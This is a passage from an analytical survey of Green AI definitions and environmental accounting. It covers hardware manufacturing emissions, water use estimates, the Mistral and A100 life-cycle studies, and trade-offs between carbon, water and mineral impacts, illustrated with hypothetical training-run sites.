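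They illustrate the point with a server built around an ordinary processor. Making it emits almost 1,200 kg, mostly for the memory chips, or about 240 kg a year over five years. Using it emits 1,634 kg a year on electricity at 400 g per kWh but 204 kg at 50 g, so manufacturing accounts for more of the emissions on the cleaner supply. They could not show the same for AI hardware. They roughly estimate that making an Nvidia H100 module, a type of GPU used to train many recent models, emits 200 kg, or 40 kg a year, while using it emits 257 kg a year even on clean power. But that estimate leaves out the host server and the cooling, which were large at both Google and Jean Zay.

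Part of their evidence is weak. They conclude from earlier work that training has so far used the most energy of any stage in a model's life, and they cite Strubell and colleagues' 284 tonnes as the emissions from training one large model, the same misreading that VentureBeat had published in 2019. Meta's figures also contradict their conclusion, with 70% of power capacity going to inference. The mistake does little harm to their definition, because it covers every stage and so doesn't depend on which one uses the most energy.

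The phrase "any category" is also ambiguous, since it can mean every category or at least one. If it means at least one, replacing all of a company's chips each year to save electricity qualifies, because it aims to reduce operational carbon, even if it raises total carbon. If it means every category, hardly any method qualifies, since most reduce one impact by increasing another. The definition also depends on a method's aim, does not require measuring the result, and sets no minimum performance. It describes a field of study well but is a poor test of a particular system. Clemm and Wimalawarne seem to have intended it as a description of the field, since their stated goal was to broaden the discussion.

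### The invented run with its hardware included

The earlier figures for the training run that uses 1,000 kWh at the servers left out hardware manufacture. Suppose that making the hardware emitted 2,000 kg of CO2e, that the hardware lasts five years, and that the run occupies it for one fiftieth of that time, or about 36 days. The run's share of the manufacturing emissions is then 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 kg. Its electricity still emits 480 kg at site P (400 g per kWh) and 60 kg at site Q (50 g per kWh).

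| | Site P | Site Q |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 480 kg | 60 kg |
| Share of hardware manufacture | 40 kg | 40 kg |
| Total | 520 kg | 100 kg |
| Embodied share | 8% | 40% |

Site Q is still far better, though it now cuts emissions by 81% instead of 88%. The value of the team's options at each site changes more.

| Change to the run | Total at P | Total at Q |
|---|---|---|
| Half the electricity, same 36 days | 280 kg (−46%) | 70 kg (−30%) |
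| Half the electricity because the run takes half the time | 260 kg (−50%) | 50 kg (−50%) |
| Same run, but the hardware lasts ten years | 500 kg (−4%) | 80 kg (−20%) |
| Half the electricity, same 36 days, but the hardware lasts only two and a half years | 320 kg (−38%) | 110 kg (+10%) |

If only electricity is counted, the first, second and fourth changes each save 50%. If hardware is counted too, finishing sooner saves more than drawing less power for the same 36 days, because it frees the machines for other work. In the last row, the team saves electricity by replacing hardware twice as often, so the run takes up one twenty-fifth of a shorter hardware life and accounts for 80 kg of manufacturing emissions. This lowers total emissions at site P but raises them at site Q.

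*EcoServe* (2025), a system for running AI models with lower carbon emissions, is based on the same concern that optimising only electricity use can lead operators to upgrade too often or install more GPUs than they need. One of its methods is to run work that can wait on the underused CPUs already installed beside the GPUs.

### Secret data, shared hardware and lost comparability

Chip makers know the emissions from making their chips far better than anyone else, and for years they published nothing. Critics can reasonably ask what a total is worth if part of it is a guess. The 150 kg per GPU in the BLOOM study came from a source that itself called the number arbitrary, as Schneider and colleagues point out. (It was a lucky guess: Morand and colleagues later estimated 123 kg for a smaller-memory version of the same GPU.)

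Companies have since released more figures. Google published its footprints without revealing the sizes of its newer chips, and Schneider and colleagues say that such figures don't inherently expose a secret design. Nvidia now gives a footprint for an eight-card H100 board that works out at 164 kg per card, fairly close to the 225 kg that Morand and colleagues estimated for the same card. But Morand and colleagues put the memory at 176 kg, compared with Nvidia's 68 kg, and the processor at 16 kg, compared with Nvidia's 42 kg, so the totals are close partly because errors cancel. They left out Nvidia's newest cards because they could not find the processor sizes. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, found that one of its two data sources gave about twice the other's figure for both cards it modelled, and treats its embodied figures as uncertain by at least a factor of two.

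How much a factor-of-two uncertainty matters depends on the site. If the invented run's 40 kg could be anything from 20 to 80 kg, the total is between 500 and 560 kg at site P and between 80 and 140 kg at site Q. These ranges are precise enough for choosing between the sites, but not for deciding whether to replace the hardware at site Q.

Missing electricity data can cause larger errors. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* used its general method to estimate BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes, compared with published estimates of 50–80, because it assumed the wrong location and power supply. Secrecy about suppliers is therefore a weak reason to leave out hardware but keep operational carbon, since outsiders often have to guess that too.

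Allocating manufacturing emissions is harder to defend, because better data would not settle how to do it. Luccioni and colleagues spread the emissions from the servers at Jean Zay over six years. Léobet and colleagues used ten years, counting four years of lighter work after six years of heavy use. If they had used five years, annual manufacturing emissions would rise by 75 tonnes, the manufacturing share from 46% to about 55%, and Lucie's total from 21.1 to about 25 tonnes. Idle time raises the same problem. If the hypothetical run's hardware works only half the time, and the assessor divides the hardware's footprint over working hours alone, the run's share is 80 kg instead of 40 kg.

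The choice of accounting method matters even more for second-hand hardware. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which runs language models on discarded GPUs, calculates their footprint in two ways. One spreads the full manufacturing emissions over the chips' second life, and the other counts none of them, because the first owner already did. The first discourages reuse, and the second makes old chips appear to have no manufacturing emissions. Google's company reports follow the usual corporate standard, which counts all the emissions from making a new server in the year it is bought. Its 2023 report attributes about 32% of the company's emissions to hardware, compared with about 25% in the TPU study. The corporate figure includes consumer devices and other things unrelated to AI, but most of the gap comes from this difference in timing.

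Defenders of life-cycle accounts can reply that leaving hardware out is also a rule for sharing it, and that everybody knows the share it gives each run, zero, is wrong. They can state their own rule and test it with other hardware lifetimes, though Léobet and colleagues admit they have not yet run that test. There is also good reason to use different rules for different questions. A fixed share per hour suits a report on past emissions. For a decision about next year, the useful quantity is the extra hardware that would be made as a result, which may be close to none if the job fits into the spare hours of existing machines.

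Critics are largely right that wider accounts are harder to compare. BLOOM's 50.5 tonnes includes manufacturing and idle power, while the 70 tonnes reported for OPT, Meta's model of almost the same size, covers only the electricity for training. Comparing these totals directly understates BLOOM's advantage. Counting only training electricity, the figures are 25 tonnes for BLOOM and 70 for OPT. The gap is due almost entirely to France's low-carbon electricity, since BLOOM used a third more energy. Léobet and colleagues refused to rank Lucie against Meta's Llama 2 7B because the two totals differ in what they count and in the electricity grid, chips and amount of training text involved.

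Per-answer figures have the same problem. Elsworth and colleagues cite 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer from the assistant made by the French company Mistral, about 35 times the Gemini figure. If Google used location-based accounting for its electricity, the ratio would fall to about 12. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the remaining difference comes from the models, the length of the answers or the method.

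Publishing the components of a footprint as well as the total lets readers choose the figure that suits their purpose. Luccioni and colleagues ask developers to report energy, carbon intensity and building overhead separately. Their table lets readers use BLOOM's 24.7 tonnes for a comparison with OPT and the 50.5 tonnes for an estimate of the harm. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* likewise gives both 0.10 and 0.24 Wh. *TokWatt* (2026), an open database of energy figures for AI inference, labels its entries with their boundaries. These practices still don't make one company's life-cycle total comparable with another's.

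## 2023–2026: Water, minerals and other impacts are added

By 2023, a carbon account of an AI system could cover everything from chip manufacturing to the system's use, but it counted only greenhouse gases. It left out the water that evaporates to cool servers, the copper and gold inside them, and the pollution around the mines that supply those metals. Most research had the same gap. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 523 environmental studies of AI in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* and found that 72% concentrated on energy use or carbon dioxide, while fewer than 5% dealt with water.

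Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, call the focus on carbon alone "carbon tunnel vision". Carbon can stand in for other impacts only when they rise and fall together. A run that uses less electricity on the same grid reduces all the impacts of power stations, but moving the run to another grid or buying newer chips can cut carbon and make another impact worse.

### How much water AI uses

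The most quoted water estimates come from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper they have since revised. They add up the water that cools the data centre, the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, and the water that goes into making the hardware:

Water = Σ e · (WUE + PUE · EWIF) + (T ÷ T₀) · W

The sum runs over each hour of the job, and e is the energy the servers use in that hour. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water used on site per kWh the servers use. The electricity water intensity factor (EWIF) is the water power stations use per kWh they supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) multiplies only the EWIF term, because the power stations also supply the building's cooling and other overheads. In the last term, W is the water used to make the hardware, T is the length of the job and T₀ is the hardware's lifetime. The job is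 assigned a share of W equal to T/T₀, the same rule Wu and colleagues used for embodied carbon. Li and colleagues leave this term out of their results because chip makers publish too little data. It may be large, since Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain.

For GPT-3, Li and colleagues start from Patterson and colleagues' estimate that training used 1,287 MWh. They calculate that in Microsoft's average US data centre, this would consume 0.7 million litres of water on site and 4.7 million at power stations. The total of 5.4 million litres is about a tenth too high, because the 1,287 MWh already includes the data centre's overhead and Li and colleagues add it again when they multiply by PUE (power usage effectiveness). Starting from the energy used by the servers alone gives about 4.9 million litres.

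Location makes a much bigger difference. These are some of their results for Microsoft's sites:

| Location | On-site water, L per kWh | Power-station water, L per kWh | Training GPT-3, million L | Answers per 500 mL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.02 | 1.48 | 2.3 | 70.4 |
| Texas | 0.25 | 1.29 | 2.4 | 65.9 |
| US average | 0.55 | 3.14 | 5.4 | 29.6 |
| India (planned site) | 0 | 3.45 | 6.3 | 25.4 |
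| Arizona | 1.63 | 4.96 | 9.6 | 16.7 |
| Washington | 0.95 | 9.50 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

Washington state gets much of its electricity from hydropower, which emits little carbon. But hydropower reservoirs lose water to evaporation, and Li and colleagues count that loss as water consumption. These reservoirs often supply farms and towns too, so it is debatable how much of the evaporation should be attributed to electricity generation.

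Water use also varies by the hour, but it doesn't rise and fall with carbon emissions. Solar power makes midday electricity cleaner, but midday heat makes cooling towers evaporate more water. Running jobs around noon therefore emits less carbon but uses more water than running them at night. In Virginia, over five days in April 2022, the carbon emitted and the water used by power stations per kWh had almost no correlation (0.06).

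### Withdrawal, consumption and the bottle of water

Water withdrawal includes the water that a facility later returns, and consumption does not. A cooling tower returns fairly little because most of the water evaporates, and operators discharge the rest after a few cycles, when minerals have built up. Power stations return far more. In the US, they withdraw an average of 43.8 litres per kWh and consume 3.1. Withdrawal shows how much a facility competes with its neighbours for water, and consumption shows how much less water remains downstream.

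Li and colleagues projected both water withdrawal and water consumption for 2027. They took a forecast that AI would use 85–134 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide, added 10% for buildings, and multiplied mostly by US averages for water use per unit of electricity. AI would withdraw 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres, four to six times Denmark's annual withdrawal, but consume only 0.38–0.60 billion. About 98% of the withdrawal would happen at power stations.

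The withdrawal figure depends on whether it includes water that passes through hydroelectric dams. Li and colleagues leave this water out. Using another published factor that includes it, 386 litres per kWh for the US, would raise the projection to 36–57 billion cubic metres.

People who repeat the projection often lose the distinction between withdrawal and consumption. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives 4.2–6.6 billion cubic metres as AI's "water footprint". Li and colleagues use that phrase for consumption unless they specify otherwise, so a reader could overestimate consumption by a factor of eleven. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on AI's systemic environmental risks, correctly calls the figure withdrawal but compares it with Denmark's consumption.

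The other famous estimate is that GPT-3 uses a 500-millilitre bottle of water for every 10–50 medium-length answers. Li and colleagues based it on OpenAI's statement that generating 100 pages took about 0.4 kWh, from which they estimated 4 Wh per answer. At the US average for water use, this comes to 16.9 mL per answer, 65 times the 0.26 mL that Google reports for a median Gemini prompt.

Most of that gap has two causes. Google leaves out the water used by power stations, and counting it at the US average rate would raise its figure to about 1 mL per prompt. The remaining factor of 17 comes from energy use, since the estimate uses 4 Wh per request and Google's figure is 0.24 Wh. Luccioni and colleagues also measured about 4 Wh per request for BLOOM, a model of GPT-3's size, so the estimate was reasonable for such a model, but it is a poor guide to ordinary chat now. At 1 mL each, the bottle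 would cover about 500 Gemini prompts.

### Mistral's three totals

The French company Mistral AI published a life cycle assessment of its language model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. It worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed the assessment. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports three impacts.

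| Impact | Total for Large 2 | One 400-token answer | Answers that would equal the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g | 18 billion |
| Water consumed | 281 million L | 45 mL | 6 billion |
| Resource depletion | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg | 4 billion |

Assessors measure resource depletion in a common unit because some materials are far scarcer than others. They score each material by how fast people extract it relative to known reserves, and express the score as an equivalent mass of antimony, a scarce element. On the scale that Mistral AI quotes, 1 kg of gold counts as 2.35 kg of antimony, and 1 kg of copper as 0.000000161 kg.

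The last column comes from dividing the other two. Each answer accounts for a larger share of the total water and mineral use than of the total carbon emissions. One possible reason is that chips serving users are idle more often than chips used for training, so each answer carries a larger share of the hardware's footprint. Mistral AI does not explain the difference. It describes the totals as the footprint of training but gives them "as of January 2025, and after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear whether they also include answers to users.

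Mistral AI's water figure per answer is about 170 times Google's, whereas its carbon figure is 35 times Google's. This is partly because Mistral AI includes upstream impacts such as server manufacturing, while Google's water figure covers only on-site cooling. Mistral AI calls its study a first approximation, because such accounting has no agreed standard and the impact factors it needs are not public. For instance, nobody had published a reliable inventory of what goes into a GPU, so the analysts had to approximate the impacts of making the hardware, which are a significant share of the totals.

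### Taking a chip apart

Two months later, Falk and colleagues published such an inventory for Nvidia's A100, the GPU model used to train BLOOM. Cloud providers gave them broken cards. The team dismantled one, weighed and measured its parts, and dissolved some of the packaging in hot acid to find the size of the silicon inside. A laboratory then ground up most of the component groups and measured the metals in them.

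From this they assessed the card's impact from mining to disposal in 16 categories, using the European Union's standard method for product footprints. They applied the results to the training of BLOOM in France, which took 1.08 million GPU-hours, and of GPT-4 in Iowa, which took an unofficially estimated 57 million. They assumed that each card runs continuously at its full 400 watts for three years, so training GPT-4 would use up the entire lifetimes of about 2,170 cards.

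Electricity during use was the main cause of harm in ten of the 16 categories for GPT-4 and in eleven for BLOOM, and manufacturing was the main cause in the rest.

| Impact | GPT-4 (Iowa) | BLOOM (France) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Use, 96.8% | Use, 86.9% |
| Fossil resources | Use, 96.2% | Use, 98.5% |
| Nutrient pollution on land | Use, about 97% | Use, 90.1% |
| Human toxicity, cancer | Manufacture, 94.5% | Manufacture, 99.6% |
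| Minerals and metals | Manufacture, 71.2% | Manufacture, 85.1% |

For GPT-4, use also accounted for 85.8% of the water impact, and manufacturing accounted for 81.4% of the nutrient pollution in fresh water. For BLOOM, manufacturing caused 83.2% of the damage to the ozone layer.

Different parts of the card also contribute most to different impacts. The processor and its memory account for 82% of the carbon from making the card, while the heatsink, a copper block that draws heat away from the chip, accounts for under 4%. But the heatsink accounts for 91% of the cancer-related toxicity and 80% of the mineral depletion, which an engineer who looked only at carbon would miss.

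The copper result is less certain than it looks. On the scale that Mistral AI quotes, less than a tenth of a milligram of gold counts for as much as a kilogram of copper, so the gold on the circuit board would contribute far more to mineral depletion than the copper in the heatsink. Falk and colleagues found that the copper contributes more. Both assessments report mineral depletion, but they almost certainly use different scales.

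Replacing generic data with measurements changed the carbon estimate by less than 2% but raised the mineral depletion estimate by about 33%. The older carbon figures are therefore fairly reliable, more so than the figures for other impacts. Carbon estimates are still uncertain, because a second database of chip manufacturing gave a climate result for the processor and memory that differed by around 50%.

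The assessment covers only the GPU card. Including servers, cooling, networks and idle time would increase the manufacturing impact, and a shorter card life would increase it even more. If cards last one year instead of three, the cancer-related toxicity of a training run roughly triples, while its climate impact barely changes because most of it comes from electricity. This is another drawback of replacing chips early to save power, which can already raise total carbon on a clean grid.

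### Location changes more than carbon

Falk and colleagues also converted each impact into a share of a planetary boundary, an estimate of how much pressure the Earth can absorb without serious damage. They divided each boundary by the world's population to get one person's annual budget. Training GPT-4 used the climate budgets of 11,522 people, the fossil-resource budgets of 3,943 and the mineral budgets of 678.

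GPT-4's figures support concentrating on carbon, since its climate impact was 17 times its mineral impact relative to what the planet can bear. But BLOOM, trained on France's mostly nuclear electricity, used only 53 climate budgets, compared with about 100 for fine-particle pollution and nearly 200 for fossil resources, which include uranium in this method. Per GPU-hour, BLOOM's training in France used about a quarter as much of the climate budget as GPT-4's in Iowa, but 2.7 times as much of the fossil-resource budget.

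The United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates the carbon emissions, water use and land use of the electricity that AI consumes. It concludes that low-carbon power does not necessarily use little water or land. According to UN India's summary, *AI's environmental costs threaten water, land and climate*, some renewable sources cut emissions but need considerably more water and land.

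*UN Scientists* (2026), a press release from the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. The water footprint of this electricity will equal the basic domestic water needs of the 1.3 billion people of Sub-Saharan Africa, and its land footprint will exceed 14,500 square kilometres. The United Nations University's water institute (UNU-INWEH), which published the underlying report, puts the carbon footprint at 399 million tonnes.

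The press release presents these as the footprint of data centres "powering artificial intelligence". But 945 terawatt-hours is almost exactly what the IEA expects all data centres to use for every purpose, so the totals overstate AI's part. The impacts per kWh are more reliable. The land figure is about 15 square metres per thousand kWh, or 18 for the invented run's 1,200 kWh. The report also has a narrower boundary than the A100 study, because it measures the effects of electricity but does not quantify the metals used and toxic waste produced in making chips.

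Three weeks after publication, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on AI companies to disclose these impacts. According to United Nations University's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026), he also asked them to commit to running every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. The two requests are in slight tension, since a company could meet the second by choosing the kinds of renewable power that use the most water and land.

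### How far the definitions followed

Rojahn and Grum class one of the nine definitions of Green AI they collected as covering water. Verónica Bolón-Canedo, a computer scientist at the University of A Coruña, and her colleagues wrote it in 2024. As Rojahn and Grum quote it, Green AI means using sustainable methods to design, train and deploy models, so as to lower the "environmental cost and carbon footprint" of doing so.

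Carbon is the only impact named in the quoted definition, although "environmental cost" is broad enough to include water, minerals and toxic waste. The stages it lists do not include chip manufacture or hardware disposal. A reader could use the definition to count the water that evaporates at a data centre, but would have to interpret it more loosely to count the copper in a heatsink, even though manufacture causes most of the mineral depletion and cancer-related toxicity in the A100 study.

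Bolón-Canedo was more explicit in 2026, when she commented on the United Nations University report. She wrote that a data centre may have lower emissions "but at the cost of requiring more water", and praised the report for arguing that evaluations should take all such factors into account. That approach doesn't determine which data centre is greener when, for example, one has lower emissions and the other uses less water.

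### Weighing litres against kilograms

Suppose that the hypothetical 1,000 kWh training run consumes 1,000 litres of water at site P and 3,000 litres at site Q. Its electricity emits 480 kg of CO2e at P and 60 kg at Q. Moving the run from P to Q cuts emissions by 420 kg of CO2e but uses 2,000 more litres of water. The run's share of the impacts of hardware manufacture is the same at both sites, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Li and colleagues' US averages would give about 4,200 litres for such a run, but the trade-off would be the same.

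A combined score needs a weight, w, the number of kilograms of CO2e that someone considers as bad as one litre of water:

Score = kg CO2e + w × litres

Site Q has the lower score if 60 + 3,000w is less than 480 + 1,000w, which is true when w is below 0.21 kg per litre. At a higher weight per litre, site P has the lower score.

A litre of water also matters more where water is scarce. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* cites an estimate that the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint. The average server there therefore has about nine times the footprint of one elsewhere in the country. If Q is in a dry region where each litre is weighted by ten for scarcity, its 3,000 litres count as 30,000. The difference from P becomes 29,000 litres, and the threshold falls to 420 ÷ 29,000, or about 0.014 kg.

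| Value of a litre, kg CO2e | Score of P | Score of Q | Score of Q if water there is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 490 | 90 | 360 |
| 0.1 | 580 | 360 | 3,060 |
| 0.3 | 780 | 960 | 9,060 |

At a weight of 0.1, Q is clearly the better site if its water is plentiful, but more than five times worse than P if its water is scarce. The run uses the same electricity and the same number of litres in both cases.

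Converting these thresholds to money gives a rough sense of how plausible they are. If a tonne of CO2e does $100 of damage, 0.21 kg per litre is equivalent to $21 per cubic metre of water. That is far more than most households pay for tap water, so most people would probably choose Q if its water were plentiful. The scarcity threshold is equivalent to about $1.45 per cubic metre, which makes the choice much less obvious, especially since water bills seldom reflect scarcity.

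Better measurement would give more precise values for the litres, the kilograms and the scarcity multiplier, but it would not determine w, because w expresses how much someone cares about a dry river compared with a warmer climate.

Many decisions don't require weighting carbon against water. If the team halves the run's electricity at either site, both fall. A third site with 60 kg and 900 litres would be better than both P and Q whatever weight water is given. Choosing between P and Q does require a weight, because each is better on one impact. Both are therefore on the Pareto frontier, as the lower-energy and the more accurate models were in the trade-off between accuracy and energy.

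### Separate figures, agreed weights or limits

One way to deal with the conflict is to publish each impact separately and let readers weigh them, as Mistral AI and the United Nations University do. A company choosing between P and Q would see 480 kg and 1,000 litres beside 60 kg and 3,000 litres. Nobody has to agree on w, and no value judgement is hidden in a total. However, separate figures cannot support a green label or a ranking when the impacts conflict. They also become hard to read as the list grows. Few buyers could make sense of 16 columns, some in units such as "comparative toxic units for humans".

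Agreed weights make it possible to combine different environmental impacts into an overall judgment. Mistral AI suggests a scoring system to help buyers find the models that use the least carbon, water and material, and a single score would need such weights. Rojahn and Grum's proposed "Green AI balance" would use an explicit weighting scheme to place systems on a scale from less to more green. *BIRDS*, a 2026 study of language models in use, combines a group of related harms, such as toxicity on land, in fresh water and in the sea, by using published conversion factors to express them all as damage to ecosystems.

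Those factors have a scientific basis because they estimate how much each pollutant harms living things, but they work only within one kind of harm. An ecosystem score leaves out human cancer, and adding it would again mean deciding how many species a human life is worth. A committee could require everyone to use one value, which would at least make the scores comparable, but the site with the best score might still change whenever the committee changed that value.

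The third approach sets a maximum for each impact. If the limits are 500 kg and 2,000 litres, only P passes. If they are 100 kg and 5,000 litres, only Q passes. If they are 100 kg and 2,000 litres, both fail and the team has to find a better site or a smaller model. Under this rule, a saving in carbon can't make up for exceeding the water limit, and two systems can both be acceptable without anyone ranking them.

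Planetary boundaries are the obvious source of limits. Falk and colleagues' figures for BLOOM imply a climate budget of roughly 840 kg per person per year, so the invented run would use 57% of one person's annual budget at P and 7% at Q. But no one has settled how much of that budget should go to training AI. Falk and colleagues say their figures don't show whether training a model is compatible with the planet's limits, because that would require dividing the limits among all human activities. This is harder than dividing up the carbon from making a server, because everyone at least agrees on who used the server.

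A limit suits water better than a weight does, because a weight lets a small benefit to everyone cancel out a loss in one place. The 420 kg saved at Q helps everyone on Earth very slightly, while the 2,000 extra litres come from one river or aquifer. Falk and colleagues make the same point about chip factories, many of which are in East and Southeast Asia, including parts of Taiwan where droughts recur. People living near the factories bear the pollution and the demand for water whether or not they ever use the resulting AI. A limit for each river basin would protect them, but only if it applied to everyone who draws on the basin, since a cap on each training run would not stop ten companies from each running one there.

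### The risk of flattering measures

Critics of wide definitions can object that counting more impacts makes it easier to find one that makes a system look good. The operator of P can truthfully advertise its low water use, and the operator of Q its low carbon emissions. In a real case from Li and colleagues' table, Microsoft projected that its planned Indian site would use no water on site, so it could fairly advertise zero-water cooling. But training GPT-3 there would consume 6.3 million litres when the water used by power stations is included, more than the average for the company's US sites.

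Supporters of wide definitions can reply that the claim in that case misleads because it is a single figure, and that a definition based on one measure makes everyone report that way. Under a carbon-only definition, the operator of Q never has to mention water. A single metric "can hide trade-offs and shift burdens" onto places already short of water or land, according to the United Nations University report quoted in Axios' *Sobering numbers on data centers' resource needs* (2026). The A100 study shows how much a carbon figure can leave out, since manufacture accounts for less than 3% of GPT-4's training impact by carbon but 94.5% by cancer-related toxicity.

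The reply is convincing if the definition fixes the list of impacts and requires a figure for each, but not if it only mentions "environmental cost", because the company then chooses what to report. Even with a fixed list, the company has some choice of method. Databases still give different figures for chips, and scales still give different values for copper and gold, so a company that has to publish a mineral figure can look for the method that gives the lowest one. Carbon is less open to this because its accounting rules are older and more uniform. That is a good reason to trust carbon figures more than the others, but not to drop the others.

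## 2023–2026: Whether AI that helps the environment counts as Green AI

Every definition so far concerns the harm AI does to the environment. People also call AI green when it helps the environment, for example by cutting a building's heating bill or finding leaks in a gas pipeline. Schwartz and colleagues left such uses out of their definition in 2019, but a 2023 review of the field included them, and researchers have disagreed since about whether they count.

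### Two branches of Sustainable AI

The terms used in this dispute come from *Sustainable AI* (2021), a paper by Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at the University of Bonn. It distinguishes AI for sustainability, which applies AI to goals such as clean energy or healthy oceans, from the sustainability of AI, which concerns the footprint of developing and using the models. Van Wynsberghe thought the first had attracted most of the attention and the second had too little research and funding.

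Van Wynsberghe defined Sustainable AI as a movement for change throughout the life of AI products, "towards greater ecological integrity and social justice". This is broader than Green AI because it includes useful applications and social aims. She argued that anyone who promotes AI for the climate must also address the impact of building the model, so the developers of a program that balances a power grid would still have to account for the electricity it uses.

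She also proposed a "proportionality framework", in which public bodies would judge whether a task is worth the footprint of training or tuning a model for it. Software would predict the emissions of a training run, and the developers would stop the run if the prediction exceeded a limit. Her example of a use that would not be worth the footprint is tuning a large language model to screen job applicants or predict which employees will resign.

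The carbon argument in that example is weak. She took the five-cars figure as the emissions from training one model, but the highest estimate for a single training run in the same 2019 study was 652 kg. Neither her ethical objection to such software nor the framework depends on the five-cars figure, though the framework would work better with accurate numbers.

Van Wynsberghe's paper gives social justice little further attention. She said that she was not trying to work through the environmental, social and economic sides of sustainability, and mainly wanted readers to remember that AI has harmful environmental effects. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), people in AI mostly use "sustainability" to mean environmental sustainability alone. Its summary of her proposal mentions climate-positive applications and AI's environmental record but not justice.

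### The 2023 definition and the studies it left out

Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz (2023) set out to describe the whole field in *A Systematic Review of Green AI*. In July 2022 they searched three academic databases for titles that combined "green" or "sustainable" with a term for AI, and found 190 candidates, of which 16 met their criteria. They then checked every paper that cited those 16 or was cited by them, and repeated the process until they found no new studies, for a total of 98.

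Verdecchia and colleagues reviewed only studies about the environmental sustainability of AI. They explain that they set this limit to exclude work on using AI to improve the environment. They also limited the review to software, which excluded special-purpose hardware.

They sorted the 98 studies by what each one meant by Green AI, and some studies fell under more than one heading:

| What the study counts | Studies |
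|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | 81 |
| Carbon footprint | 20 |
| Ecological footprint (all impacts on nature) | 9 |

Verdecchia and colleagues defined Green AI by its ecological footprint, although the term usually refers to energy efficiency and this meaning is the least common. They argued that considering only energy oversimplifies AI's impact, and that a full account must cover more than carbon because even renewable resources are finite. Later findings on water and metals are consistent with both points.

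Their definition of Green AI covers practices "aimed at" using AI to reduce the harm that people do to nature, and/or at "mitigating the impact that AI itself can have on the natural environment". Their discussion supports only the second aim, and their selection rule had removed the studies that could have supported the first.

The mismatch is clearest where they compare their work with an earlier review that covered both AI for environmental sustainability and the environmental sustainability of AI. They say that theirs concentrates on the latter and maps the entire Green AI literature. But their definition of Green AI includes both kinds of work, and their review excluded the first, so it can't have mapped the entire literature.

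The "and/or" also means that helping with waste is enough, so a program that sorts recycling qualifies however much electricity it uses. Because the definition says "aimed at", the program qualifies even if it fails to help. Clemm and Wimalawarne's definition from the following year has the same weakness, but it at least limits the aim to AI's own impact.

Careless claims were already a problem in the narrower field. Of the 98 studies, 27 reported an energy saving as a percentage, and Verdecchia and colleagues put the range at 13% to 115%. A saving cannot exceed 100% of the original consumption. The 115% figure probably comes from dividing the saving by the new consumption instead of the old. By that method, a cut from 215 kWh to 100 kWh would be reported as 115% instead of 53%.

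Few academics adopted the wide version. Of the nine definitions in Rojahn and Grum's table, it is the only one that clearly includes AI that reduces human impact on the environment. Alzoubi and Mishra's 2024 definition refers to "the application of AI technology" with an emphasis on environmental sustainability, which could be read as including such AI or not. Twenty other works in the review use the wording of Schwartz and colleagues.

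Companies have preferred the wider definition. The Spanish energy company Iberdrola divides Green AI into "green in AI", which covers efficient algorithms, hardware and data centres, and "green by AI", which covers uses such as smart transport and sustainable farming. Both lists in Iberdrola's *Difference between Green by AI and Green in AI* come from *A review of green artificial intelligence* by Bolón-Canedo, Morán-Fernández and colleagues (2024). Iberdrola's web page about Green AI counts better weather forecasts and models for managing electricity markets as "green by AI", though an energy company would want those tools anyway.

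### The 2024 separation

Cruz, Franch Gutierrez and Martínez-Fernández (2024), one of whom co-wrote the 2023 definition, take the opposite view in *Innovating for Tomorrow*. They define Green AI as a field that "aims to make AI systems environmentally sustainable". They call the use of AI to make something else greener, such as farming, "AI for Green", and ask for a clear separation between the two.

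Their reason is that the two need different methods and scientific backgrounds. A software engineer can make a crop-monitoring model smaller, but judging whether it reduces fertiliser use takes someone who understands soil. This is a good reason for separate research communities but a weaker one for separate definitions, since plenty of fields combine several kinds of expertise, and the same authors call Green AI itself "trans-disciplinary".

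The three researchers who proposed the wide definition in 2023 later signed a research agenda, *Greening AI-enabled Systems with Software Engineering* (Cruz, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a 29-person workshop in Lausanne. The agenda covers energy measurement, benchmarks, software architecture, research methods and education, all as ways to reduce the impact of AI-enabled systems. Even the section titled "Evaluating AI for Sustainability" is about measuring the energy and carbon of AI. The three researchers have therefore mostly worked with the narrow definition, both before and after proposing the wide one.

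### How good the evidence of benefit is

The best argument for the wide version is that AI could prevent far more emissions than it causes. The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about four times the emissions it projects for all data centres that year in its main projection, and three times those in its highest. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that the cuts would equal about 5% of energy-related emissions.

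The estimate adds up many modest improvements and doesn't assume any scientific breakthroughs. A better fuel mix in cement making can improve energy efficiency by more than 2%, better routes and driving can improve it by 5–10%, and control of heating and ventilation can save around 10% of a building's energy. A definition of Green AI that excluded savings on this scale would seem to leave out most of what AI could do for the climate.

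But the figure assumes that people widely adopt these applications, and the IEA says that nothing currently under way would ensure this. If the savings rise in proportion to adoption, reaching a quarter of the potential would only offset the data centres' emissions in the main projection. The agency adds that the total effect could be marginal, and that people switching from public transport to self-driving cars could offset some of the gains.

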